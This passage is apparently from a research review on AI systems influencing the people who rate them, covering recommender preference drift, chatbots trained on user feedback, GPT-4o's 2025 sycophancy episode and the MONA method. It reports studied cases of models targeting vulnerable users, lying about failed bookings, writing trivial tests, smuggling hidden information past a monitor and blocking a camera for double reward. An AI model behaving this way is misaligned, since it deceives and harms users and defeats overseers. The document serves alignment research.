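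Swapping worked well in the unit tests. It brought cooperation close to the level of simple learners in most settings and prevented the Q-learning failure in every run. The main exception was a population of ten with selection after every step, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

It failed in a simulated news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users always become more interested in whatever topic the recommender puts at the top. They also use the service more if they like what they see, so a type of user that the recommender serves well makes up a growing share of the audience. Twenty recommenders learn to predict clicks, each with its own copy of the audience.

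Population-based training made these recommenders accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests change sooner and further. At the same accuracy, recommenders trained this way changed users' interests more than the others did if accuracy was above 60%. Below 60% they changed them less, perhaps because a recommender has to be fairly good before it can benefit from its influence. Swapping did not noticeably reduce the change in users' interests, and when used without population-based training, swapping mainly made learning harder.

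Krueger and colleagues suggest that swapping works poorly in this setting because the audiences grow apart, so the best choice for one may be wrong for another. Farquhar and colleagues add that recommenders eventually return to audiences they have already changed, so swapping weakens the incentive to change them but doesn't remove it.

### The recommendation experiment

Farquhar and colleagues used the same simulation to test path-specific objectives, treating users' interests as the delicate state. They kept the ten types of user, ten types of article and twenty environments, ran each method for 2,000 steps, and repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds.

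They made the cut in the copying step. Every ten steps, population-based training normally compares recommenders by how well they predict the users they have helped to shape. Farquhar and colleagues instead calculated each score as though users' interests had followed a baseline. They tried a version of each of the three baselines described earlier:

- users keep their original interests;
- users' interests develop as they would under random recommendations;
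- each user's favourite topic becomes slightly more of a favourite at every step.

All three baselines reduced the drift in users' interests with little loss of accuracy, and each added less than 15% to the training time. The baseline that simulated random recommendations worked slightly better than the other two. Context swapping also reduced drift at first, because it slowed learning. Later it made the recommenders more accurate by keeping them from fitting one audience too closely, and users' interests ended up drifting more.

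Some drift remained even under random recommendations because of how the simulated users change. Each user has a score for each topic, equal to the probability that the user clicks on it. Seeing a topic adds 0.003 to its score, and the program then rescales all ten scores so that their squares add up to 1.

In one example, a user is equally interested in every topic and clicks on each 32% of the time. After seeing one topic 100 times, the user clicks on it 56% of the time and on each of the others 28%. Seeing every topic ten times would leave these rates almost unchanged. Random recommendations still gradually even out the interests of people with strong tastes, because they add equally to a person's interest in every topic.

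This rule does not depend on why the recommender shows a topic. An accurate recommender with no incentive to change its users still shows them their favourite topics repeatedly, which narrows their tastes. The path-specific objective removes only the extra drift that comes from selecting recommenders that score higher because of it.

How much real people's preferences would still drift depends on how they respond to repetition. In Farquhar and colleagues' simulation, people grow fonder of what they see, while in Knight's model they can tire of it. Both are plausible for different people and topics, so we can't tell from either simulation how much a real feed trained this way would change its users.

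### Predicting changes and penalising them

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, penalise changes in taste directly. They train a neural network on records of what a service showed people and which items they chose, to infer each person's current tastes and predict their next choice. They then simulate how the same people's tastes would change under a new recommender before its release.

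Their recommender maximises the sum over time of

E[r(uₜ) + ν₁ · r(u₀) + ν₂ · r(uₜ^random)]

where r(u) is how much the item a user chose is worth to someone with tastes u. The user's tastes at that moment are uₜ, their original tastes are u₀, and uₜ^random are the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations. The weights ν₁ and ν₂ set how much the last two judgements count. A recommender scores well only if its choices would also have pleased the people its users were originally, and the people they might have become without it.

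Each column of the table shows how the same choices score under a different set of tastes. The long-term recommenders used reinforcement learning to maximise the total over ten steps, while the short-term ones optimised only for the next step.

| Recommender | Current tastes | Original tastes | Tastes after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
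| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-term, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender without a penalty satisfied its users' final preferences better than any other recommender, but those users would have found its choices worthless before their preferences changed. The penalty largely corrected this but reduced engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but a company that depends on engagement might disagree.

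These results show what can happen but don't measure how often it happens. Carroll and colleagues deliberately made some tastes more predictable than others so that manipulation would be rewarded. The results in the table also come from training with direct access to the simulated users, and a real company would not have that kind of access to its users.

When recommenders were trained using only the neural network's predictions, the network's predicted total across the three judgements was still higher for the penalised long-term recommender than for the unpenalised one. But the predicted total for the unpenalised recommender was 7.17, when the true total was 3.36. For the penalised recommender, the predicted total was 15.15 and the true total was 15.52. The predictions were least accurate for the recommender that changed its users most, the kind designers most need to detect.

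Unlike a path-specific objective, a penalty covers side effects as well as changes that increase the system's reward. But it also gives the recommender an incentive to keep people's tastes from changing. Krueger and colleagues would often rather remove the incentive to change people's tastes, so that good arguments or evidence can still change them. Carroll and colleagues allow for natural change by including random recommendations in the baseline for their penalty. However, random recommendations only roughly approximate having no recommender, and they also changed people in Farquhar and colleagues' simulation.

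### Serving people as they were

Everitt and colleagues' proposal for news feeds, described earlier, is simpler. It rewards the feed according to a *frozen preference model*, a model of users' original tastes that designers have stopped updating. This suits services whose users' tastes change little.

The model also preserves whatever tastes people had when designers froze it. If Bob was a conspiracy theorist then, the best policy is to keep showing him conspiracy posts, and to draw him back if he starts to lose interest. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* calls this *lock-in*. In its other example, a therapy chatbot learns Charlie's preferences when he endorses an unhealthy way of thinking. The chatbot keeps encouraging that thinking, which he might otherwise have come to question.

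Updating the model at intervals may not help, because Bob would ask for more conspiracy posts each time. The experiment on X suggests a related problem with existing services. Anyone who measured users' preferences there today would also record the effects of the accounts the algorithm had led them to follow.

Freezing the preferences that a system serves does not guarantee that it won't change what the person wants. The same paper adapts a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet but who would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his original ambition would push him into poetry, which would change his preferences, and keep him there even though he was unhappy.

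### Changes that people want

People also want some of their tastes to change. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) mention that one of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. Suppose he clicks on 10% of the mushroom recipes he is shown and 40% of the pasta recipes, and that seeing 20 mushroom recipes would raise his click rate on them to 60%. A feed that scores recipes by his present tastes counts each mushroom recipe as 0.1 clicks and keeps showing him pasta. It cannot plan to help him enjoy mushrooms, because its calculation leaves out how the recipes would change his tastes.

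A feed that maximised clicks over a year would show him the mushrooms. For the same reason, it would convert Bob, or make the cat lover in the earlier example prefer pandas. In each case the feed gets fewer clicks now but turns the person into someone who clicks more later. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* points out that changing the story in such an example, but not the mathematics, can make objectionable influence seem desirable. So a formula that uses only the rewards and the probability of each change cannot always distinguish welcome influence from manipulation.

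Ashton and Franklin conclude that a recommender has to know people's *meta-preferences*, their preferences about their own preferences. Someone may enjoy a film and wish they didn't, or dislike exercise and wish they liked it. Ashton and Franklin criticise frozen preferences, Carroll and colleagues' penalty and path-specific objectives for leaving out meta-preferences. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes permissible changes in preference from manipulation.

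Defenders of the cut can reply that it still allows people's tastes to change. The mushroom sceptic can search for mushroom recipes and learn to like mushrooms, and the feed has no incentive to stop him. This is a good answer to the objection that the cut traps people, but it doesn't make the feed more useful to someone who wants help changing their tastes. Designers also still have to make the ethical decision, discussed earlier, about which tastes to protect.

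### Asking people

Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender that can predict how an item will change someone should ask for that person's consent before showing it, much as film ratings warn viewers about a film's content. The system could also show people the preferences it has inferred and let them make corrections.

Asking people what they want is becoming more practical. *A Description is Worth a Million Clicks*, by Cruz, Bjerre-Nielsen and colleagues, reports that a language model given people's past reviews and descriptions of products predicted their choices, without further training, about as well as a standard method that had learned from around a million interactions. *You’ve Changed. Shouldn’t Your Algorithm?* (Trattner, 2026) reports that Facebook introduced controls in October 2026 that let people describe their interests in their own words. Facebook still combines these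 instructions with its existing signals, so people's behaviour can still count against what they ask for.

Trattner argues that a deliberate request today should count for more than last month's clicks. Designers cannot tell from watch time whether someone finished a video out of enjoyment, out of fear or to check whether it was true. On this view, they could hold fixed a person's stated wish to change instead of their current tastes. The system could then recommend mushroom recipes because a user asked to learn to like mushrooms, but it would get no extra reward for making that user easier to predict.

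Requests can conflict, however. In another example from *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to forget that and order fast food. An assistant that always followed her first request would never let her change her mind. Always following the latest would leave her unable to commit herself in advance, and would give an assistant that benefits from her giving in a reason to wear down her resolve. Ashton and Franklin acknowledge that their own proposal has a similar weakness, because a recommender could manipulate people's meta-preferences and then satisfy them. They consider meta-preferences more stable than ordinary tastes, but nobody knows how hard it would be for a recommender to change them.

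The 2024 paper about Bob and Alice also describes a rule meant to avoid choosing between a person's earlier and later selves. Under this rule, a system is acceptable only if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person could come to have. This allows influence that is welcome under all of those preferences, but where they conflict strongly, as Bob's do, doing nothing may be the only option left. The paper suggests that designers should then ask whether to build the system at all.

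It also points out that people help one another acceptably without a theory that settles such cases, and expresses the hope that AI systems can do the same. What counts as acceptable probably depends on the service. People who take a language course, like the tutor's pupils in the earlier example, want it to change them, while someone who opens a news feed to find out what happened today has not asked it to change their politics.

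## Language models trained on the approval of users and overseers

A chatbot trained on its users' ratings has much the same incentives as a news feed trained on clicks, but it has more ways to act on them because it can write flattery, false reassurance or advice fitted to one person's weaknesses, rather than only choose among existing posts. Developers have usually trained chatbots on the judgements of paid raters. Users' reactions are free and show directly what customers like, so companies have a commercial reason to train on those too.

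### Training on simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what models learn from such training. The models were small, mainly Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated the replies. After each round, training made replies like the best-rated ones more likely and replies like the worst-rated ones less likely.

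| Conversation | What pleased the simulated user | What the models learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy: the user is tempted by something harmful, such as drugs | Support for giving in | To encourage it |
| Booking: the booking tool fails where the user can't see it | Not hearing about an error | To claim that the booking succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice: the user is unsure whether to try something harmful | Having tried it and enjoyed it | To leave out the risks |
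| Politics: the question reveals the user's opinion | Agreement | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The models learned these behaviors within a few rounds. Before training, they behaved well in almost every setting, apart from giving some bad advice and tending to agree with users about politics. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) also became more harmful.

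In these first runs every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy conversations with only 2% of users open to influence and the other 98% preferring sound advice. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% and behaved properly with everyone else. It recognised the vulnerable users from a description of their character, and learned to target them even when the description did not call them gullible.

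An illustrative calculation shows why the sensible majority didn't prevent this. Suppose sound advice earns an average rating of 0.9 from most users and 0.3 from the vulnerable 2%, while harmful encouragement earns 0 from most users and 1 from the vulnerable 2%. Giving everyone sound advice earns 0.888 on average, and encouraging everyone earns 0.02. Encouraging only the vulnerable users earns 0.902, the highest of the three. A larger share of sensible users would shrink this advantage but never reverse it, as long as the model can tell the two groups apart.

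Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations, though they improved the model's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. The second was to have another language model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking conversations it led the model to stop lying about failed bookings and instead subtly steer users away from booking at all, which the filter was less likely to catch.

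### Which models exploit which users

The 2024 experiments did not establish how much their results depended on the model and how much on the situation. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 chat models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on adapted versions of the therapy, advice and politics conversations. Half of the simulated users were open to influence. The researchers mainly measured how much more harmful a model's replies were to those users than to the others.

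Larger models exploited vulnerable users less in therapy conversations (the rank correlation between size and exploitation was −0.84) but more in the other two settings, advice (+0.81) and politics (+0.72).

To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues changed the advice setting step by step until it resembled the therapy one. Telling the model it was a therapist was enough to remove the tendency of larger models to exploit users more. The correlations came close to those for therapy only when the prompt also described the user as vulnerable and the vulnerable users' messages no longer revealed this by asking for validation. Larger models seem to respond better to an explicit warning, but they are also better at noticing and exploiting a subtle weakness.

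The training method probably matters too. Williams and colleagues trained on the 10 best-rated and 10 worst-rated of every 160 conversations. If 1% of conversations contain a harmful reply and those conversations get the highest ratings, they make up about 16% of the positive examples. Eshuijs and colleagues compared each reply with only four others to the same prompt, so a model had to produce harmful replies fairly often before training could reinforce them.

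The models could also score well with the simulated users without doing harm. In therapy and advice conversations, for example, asking the user questions raised the rating. It is unknown whether real users are as easy to please harmlessly. The largest of these models is also small by current standards.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

Training on real users' ratings contributed to a public failure in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, noticeably *sycophantic*, meaning too eager to please. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

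The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This was an early assessment of several changes made at once, so it doesn't establish how much of the problem the ratings caused.

User approval also influenced the decision to release the model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, and OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy. But a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, and the company released it on that basis. As with recommenders, repeatedly keeping the version users like best selects for models that please them, even if no user's rating is used in training.

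In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That may discourage flattery that people come to resent, but it also lengthens the period over which the model can benefit from its influence. A chatbot rewarded for satisfaction months later could gain by making people dependent on it, just as a feed could gain by converting Bob to conspiracy theories. OpenAI later promised to block releases over behaviour problems even when user trials look good. This is closer to a cut because it limits what a model can gain by charming the people who try it.

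### Cuts already in common use

Many developers already block part of the path from a chatbot's replies to its reward, whether or not they intend to prevent manipulation.

Some language models are trained on a fixed dataset of pairs of replies that people have already compared. The model cannot change those comparisons, so it gains nothing by influencing the people who made them. But if those people preferred flattery, the model learns to flatter. The protection also lasts only until the next dataset is collected. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) points out that developers repeatedly retrain many models on new batches of user feedback, so one version of a model can influence the people whose ratings train the next. The paper also shows that a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users is enough to spread false information through a model's replies.

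Others use the comparisons to train a *reward model*, a network that predicts how people would rate a reply, and then freeze it. The chatbot cannot change the frozen reward model, but it can find replies that the reward model overrates. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) cites research in which a model's true performance rose and then fell as training optimized it more strongly for an imperfect reward model's scores. A reward model also picks up the weaknesses of its raters. If they gave high ratings to replies that talked them into something, it will give similar replies high scores.

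*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) shows how this can happen with real users. It describes a reward model trained on the "Love" reactions that people gave to the Meta AI chatbot's replies. This model sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals, because people seldom react warmly to being refused. The training therefore combined it with two other reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. GPT-4o's reward also combined several signals, so such a mixture works only while the other signals carry enough weight.

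Ratings from people outside the conversation give stronger protection. Williams and colleagues note that a model usually has no information about its rater, so it cannot target that person's weaknesses. An outside rater also has no personal interest in being told, for example, that another drink would be fine. The model can still exploit weaknesses that most raters share. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people pairs of manipulative and neutral replies in 11 scenarios. Participants readily noticed blatant tactics, but often accepted flattery, politeness and wordiness as normal chatbot behaviour. Professional raters may do better, but Williams and colleagues cite an experiment in which training on human raters' judgements taught models to mislead those raters about factual and coding questions.

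Many chatbots train on one reply at a time, with no credit from later turns. A model trained this way gains nothing by preparing a user to give a favourable rating later in the conversation, but it can still gain an immediate one through flattery. The therapy and politics conversations in Williams and colleagues' study each consisted of a single exchange, and the models still learned to encourage drug use and agree with extremists.

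Each of these practices also loses information that only users have. An outside rater can judge whether advice sounds sensible, but only the user finds out whether it worked. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Developers could keep much of that information by having staff investigate low ratings, without using the ratings as a reward. They could also measure the deployment mismatch by asking outside raters to judge a sample of the replies that users have rated. When raters and users disagree, either the raters missed something useful or the users liked something bad for them, and someone has to read the conversations to find out which.

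### MONA's objective

Training on one reply at a time suits a chatbot that answers separate questions. It is harder to apply to an agent that writes software or processes applications, because the agent's early steps matter mainly for what they make possible later. Researchers at Google DeepMind developed MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, for such agents.

The method targets *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent gets a high score in a way its designers would not want, and needs at least two steps to do it. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes this pay because it credits each action with the whole return, including rewards from later steps. MONA instead favours the action a that maximises

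r^I(s, a) + r^A(s, a)

where s is the current state, r^I is the immediate reward for the step, and r^A is the overseer's approval, a forecast of how useful the step will be later. The overseer has to make this forecast without seeing what the step led to. The agent can still follow a long plan, but only one whose steps look worthwhile to the overseer in advance.

Suppose a programming agent writes tests for a piece of software and then writes the software. It earns up to 0.1 for the quality of its tests and up to 1 for the share of those tests that its software passes. The scores below are illustrative.

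| Tests the agent writes | Score for the tests | Score for the software | Credit to the test-writing step, ordinary training | Credit to the test-writing step, MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Trivial | 0.09 | 1.00 | 1.09 | 0.09 |

Ordinary training teaches the agent to write trivial tests, because it can then pass them easily. Under MONA, the score for passing the tests no longer counts towards the step of writing them, so the agent learns to write better tests as long as the overseer scores them slightly higher. The overseer doesn't need to detect the trick or even know that it is possible.

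That small difference matters because an overseer who checked only whether each test was correct would score trivial tests as highly as thorough ones, and MONA would give the agent no reason to prefer either. When Filan raised this problem, David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, replied that the automatic rater in their experiment probably also had a slight preference for thorough tests. They had not tried a rater that judged correctness alone. Lindner expects human overseers to have similar preferences, because the first step of a trick usually looks odd to someone who wants the task done well.

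### Three tests of MONA

*MONA* compares the method with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. In each, both methods receive the same scores for the same steps and differ only in whether later scores count towards earlier actions.

In the first task, programming, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests and then a solution for each of 649 training problems. The model was instructed to program badly because it was otherwise too good at such problems to have much left to learn. In ten runs of each method, the ordinary agent learned to write trivial tests and earned more training reward than the MONA agent, but the MONA agent did better on separate, high-quality tests that neither had seen.

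In the second environment, the same kind of model assessed invented loan applications. It first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan based only on the rewritten version. The designers arranged the data so that nationality predicted the correct answer every time, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewritten version.

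Both agents almost entirely avoided the monitor's penalties, but the ordinary agent still scored higher than it could have without knowing the nationality. It had learned to pass on the information in a form that the monitor didn't recognise. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the original applications, its performance fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about as well as an agent could without using nationality, and the same change didn't affect its performance. The researchers ran each method five times.

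The third environment is a small grid called Camera Dropbox. The agent earns 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 points for every step. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent can therefore score twice by first blocking the camera's view with one box. Approval in this test was calculated from how well an agent behaving as intended would do from each position.

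The researchers also used this environment to test settings between MONA and ordinary training by varying the horizon, the number of later steps whose rewards counted. Longer horizons made the agent more likely to block the camera. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to learn the task. Even with large errors, there were horizons at which the agent learned the task without learning to block the camera, but a developer who couldn't recognise that trick would have trouble finding them.

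The test in a fourth environment was inconclusive. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this but did not settle on it, so there was no collusion for MONA to prevent.

### When the overseer has to learn

Heath rebuilt Camera Dropbox and ran new experiments in it. The first two rows of the table come from results MONA's developers had published, so they don't independently confirm the finding. The third comes from Heath's experiments, in which a simple program gave the approval after learning from examples to recognise intended and unintended behaviour.

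| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The last agent was harmless mainly because it rarely achieved anything. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and mostly ran each setting once. With more training, it might have learned to do the task or to block the camera. These results are weak evidence about whether MONA stays safe with a learned overseer, but they show how much its usefulness can depend on good approval. Heath did not test either of the language-model environments.

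### How outcomes can get back into approval

An overseer who wants better forecasts will be tempted to look at the outcomes of the agent's actions. *MONA* tested one version of this in the loan environment. After the agent rewrote an application, a frozen model made the loan decision, and the agent received approval based on whether that decision was correct. The agent learned to pass the applicant's nationality to the frozen model, and the hidden discrimination returned even though the agent was still learning from one step at a time.

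The paper ranks several ways of forming approval by how much they depend on outcomes. The safest is for overseers to ask whether the step would help them finish the task themselves. This is restrictive, because people can recognise many good plans that they could not carry out. A less restrictive method, similar to the one in the main experiments, is to judge how useful the step would be if the agent continued. The overseer could also consult a prediction market, but traders might notice the hidden signal and correctly predict a high score, which would raise the agent's approval without anyone mentioning the signal. The method that depends most on outcomes is to wait for the real result and give it as approval, which is equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning.

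### Exploits within one step

MONA does not prevent exploits that fit inside a single step. In the programming environment, agents occasionally wrote code that checked for the exact test inputs and returned the expected answers without solving the problem. The researchers discouraged this with a penalty for long programs. They argue that single-step exploits are easier to find and fix because there are fewer places to hide them. That depends on designers choosing steps small enough to judge, perhaps a single computer command rather than writing and running an entire program.

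Flattering someone or talking them into something also takes only one step. A MONA agent keeps its instrumental control incentive over the immediate results of its current action, including the overseer's approval, so it can gain by making a step look more useful than it is. Letting the agent explain its step first could help an honest overseer understand it, but would also give the agent another chance to persuade them. Richard Ngo's propaganda book example, described earlier, goes further because the overseer's own forecast misleads them.

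MONA would have helped with only some of what Williams and colleagues found. In the advice conversations, the model encouraged people to do something harmful because they would then rate later replies more highly. MONA would remove the credit the model gets from those later ratings. But it would not stop a model from telling a user that a failed booking had succeeded, if that user was the overseer and gave an immediate thumbs-up. Using an overseer who can see the booking tool's error message would prevent this.

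### What short-sighted training costs

*MONA* proves that the agent still behaves optimally if the approval for each step equals the total reward an optimal agent would expect to earn afterwards. A weaker result, which may be more useful, is that the trained agent does at least as well as a particular expert if the approval equals what that expert would expect to earn afterwards. This is because the agent takes the action in each state that would be best if the expert took over next, and the expert's own choice is always among the options.

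Both results assume that training succeeds completely and that the overseer's forecasts are exact. Real overseers will sometimes undervalue a good step because they cannot see where it leads. The paper's example is a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. Top players first thought it was a blunder and only later recognised it as brilliant. An agent trained on their approval would probably never have learned it. That would be a pure loss in Go, because the rules define winning exactly. When the reward only roughly measures what people want, a move that nobody understands may be either brilliant or an exploit, and MONA keeps the agent from learning either kind.

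The paper advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, because monitoring could still catch most exploits and the damage they could do was limited. It reserved the method for more capable systems, and for cases where even a low rate of hidden failures would be unacceptable.

MONA also does not guarantee that the agent will avoid multi-step exploits. If the first step of an exploit happens to look good to the overseer, the agent can arrive at the exploit by chance. The researchers consider this much less dangerous than an agent that searches for exploits, and they think it is unlikely in realistic settings.

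### What pretraining has already taught

A robot that trains in a crowd that cannot see it gets no practice at frightening people, but a language model is exposed to examples of influence before any training on approval. During *pretraining*, it learns to predict enormous amounts of text, mostly written by people, including sales pitches, love letters, propaganda and the replies they received. Removing the model's influence on people during later training removes a reward for influencing them, but does not remove the ability to do so.

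Eshuijs and colleagues' experiments offer some support for this objection. They trained two models of about 7 billion parameters that had been pretrained but not safety-trained. In the therapy conversations, these models became about as exploitative as the smallest chat models, while chat models of the same size showed little or no exploitation. This restraint therefore came from safety training, and without it the models readily learned to exploit people when rewarded for it.

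Models can also influence people without being rewarded for it, if someone tells them to. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people ask a GPT-4o chatbot for everyday advice, and measured their beliefs on a 100-point scale before and after. Some versions of the chatbot had written instructions to pursue a hidden aim, such as making people more dependent on it or selling them something. Language models could predict from the conversations how far a person's belief would move, and their predictions correlated with the actual changes at about 0.3 to 0.5.

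Shen and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which chatbots with hidden aims moved people towards harmful financial and emotional choices. Chatbots given only the aim did nearly as well as those also given explicit psychological tactics, so they evidently needed little instruction in technique. The chatbots ran on GPT-4o, which had been both pretrained and trained on human feedback, so the experiment can't show which kind of training taught it to persuade. In either case, removing a chatbot's influence on people during training doesn't protect them from a company that later instructs it to manipulate them.

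The objection is weaker as an argument against cuts, because a model that can manipulate people doesn't necessarily do so. Williams and colleagues' models mostly behaved well until training rewarded them for behaving badly. Three of the models that Eshuijs and colleagues tracked at first treated vulnerable users no worse than others, and one of these later became highly exploitative. In these experiments, the reward led models that could already manipulate people to do so habitually, and a cut would have removed that reward.

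Removing a model's influence on people during training is less certain to get rid of a habit the model already has. In one Camera Dropbox run, MONA training started with an agent that already blocked the camera, and the agent stopped doing it. But the approval in that environment favoured the intended route. If an overseer gives a flattering reply and a plain one the same score, those scores won't train a model that already flatters to stop.

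Training can also make a model more manipulative as a side effect. Shi and colleagues cite research where making models warmer and more empathetic also made them more sycophantic and less reliable, especially with users who expressed vulnerability. Developers who want an honest chatbot therefore have to reward honesty as well as remove the reward for influence.

### Whether habits carry over

Companies often train one model for many tasks, so it matters whether habits learned in one task appear in others. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, harmful behaviour consistently spread to other topics within the same kind of conversation, and often to different kinds of conversation. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) describes earlier work in which models trained on narrow sets of unsafe examples began to behave harmfully or deceptively in unrelated areas. Eshuijs and colleagues cite an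 experiment in which models that had learned easy exploits went on to tamper with their own reward without being trained to. They cite another in which learning to exploit flaws in realistic training tasks made a model misbehave more generally, although more varied safety training helped.

Other results suggest that such habits can stay narrow. The model that targeted 2% of therapy users scored no worse than before on general tests of flattery and toxic language. However, the larger models that behaved best in therapy conversations were among the worst when giving advice, so good behaviour in one setting does not reliably predict good behaviour in another.

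If habits do carry over, one part of training can undo a cut made in another. A company might use MONA to train a model as a programming agent, then train the same model as a chatbot on thumbs-up ratings. What the model learned about pleasing users could then affect how it presents its programs to the people who approve them.

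## How to check what a cut removed and what it broke

A cut in one part of training can leave another influence path open. It can also make the agent worse at dealing with people who respond to it. Developers can test for both problems, starting on paper and ending with real users.

### Drawing the graph

The easiest test is to draw the causal graph of the whole system and look for a directed path from the agent's decision, through a person, to its reward. *PyCID* (Fox, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) presents a free Python library that does this search. The user lists the graph's arrows and marks which nodes are decisions and which are rewards. For the news feed discussed earlier, the program finds a possible instrumental control incentive over users' opinions when the reward is actual clicks, but none when the reward is clicks predicted by a separately trained user model.

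Retraining that model on clicks from the same users adds a path to the graph:

```
posts ──► opinions ──► retrained user model ──► later predicted clicks
```

If those later clicks count towards the recommender's reward, the incentive can return. Developers can easily leave retraining out of the graph because it happens after the episode being studied. Memory is easy to miss for the same reason, since an assistant that remembers its users can influence someone in one conversation and benefit in the next. An agent with no access to its rater can also exert influence through other agents, for example by briefing one that talks to the rater. The graph should also include the staff who choose which version to release if users' reactions affect their choice.

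According to the Causal Incentives project's *PyCID* page, the software's incentive analysis covers only diagrams with a single decision, so a developer has to treat the choice of a whole policy as one decision. The software also cannot check whether the arrows are right. In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (Hahm, Jin and colleagues, 2025), language models used PyCID to draw diagrams of their own tasks before acting. An automatic check caught loops and disconnected parts, but a diagram can pass that check and still lack an important arrow. Drawing the diagrams seemed to help. In a test of harmful computer code, agents based on GPT-4o refused 47% of cases, compared with 31% under an ordinary safety prompt.

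### Training and testing with and without responses

The graph shows which incentives are possible, but not how much a trained agent depends on people yielding to it. Developers can measure this by training one agent among people who respond to it and another among people who don't, then testing each in both settings. The *reliance gap* is an agent's score when people respond to it minus its score when they ignore it. The numbers in this table are invented.

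| Training | Success when people respond | Success when people ignore the agent | Reliance gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People respond | 96% | 60% | 36 points |
| People ignore the agent | 93% | 90% | 3 points |

The first agent depends heavily on other people's cooperation, and the cut removed most of that dependence. It also lowered the success rate among people who respond by 3 points. In the real grid from *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling*, the reliance gap was 48.6 points without the cut and 3.0 with it, and the cut did not lower the success rate.

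Real crowds contain both kinds of people, so the better choice depends on how many ignore the agent. Suppose that each agent's success rate in the invented example falls linearly as p, the share of people who ignore the agent, rises. The first agent then succeeds in 96 − 36p per cent of runs and the second in 93 − 3p per cent. The second agent does better when p is above 1/11, or about 9%.

A straight line is only a guess, because one unresponsive person in a doorway may be enough to cause a crash, so testers have to try mixed crowds directly. *Optimal-Horizon Social Robot Navigation in Heterogeneous Crowds* tests three ratios of responsive to unresponsive pedestrians, with 250 unseen cases for each model. *A Hybrid Approach to Indoor Social Navigation* (2025) trained its robot only among cooperative pedestrians and tested it separately with each kind. It then averaged its detailed measures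 over the two tests and called the result "mixed". This average hides the reliance gap and does not show what happens when both kinds of people are in the same room.

A large gap can come from unfamiliar behaviour as well as lost cooperation, as the BehaviorBench results suggested. Testers can separate the two causes by adding people who respond in ways the agent did not see in training. If the agent copes with them and fails only when people ignore it, lost cooperation is the more likely cause.

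A small gap does not prove the agent is considerate either. A robot could drive at everyone, brake at the last moment for those who stay put, and still reach its goal in both crowds.

### Comparing the agent's action with a default

Testers could detect that robot's effect on people by running each scene twice from the same starting point, once with the robot's chosen action and once with a default action such as waiting. Any difference in what the people do is the robot's influence on them.

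Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula for influence between agents:

c = Σⱼ D_KL[ p(aⱼ | a, sⱼ) ‖ Σ_ã p(aⱼ | ã, sⱼ) · p(ã | sⱼ) ]

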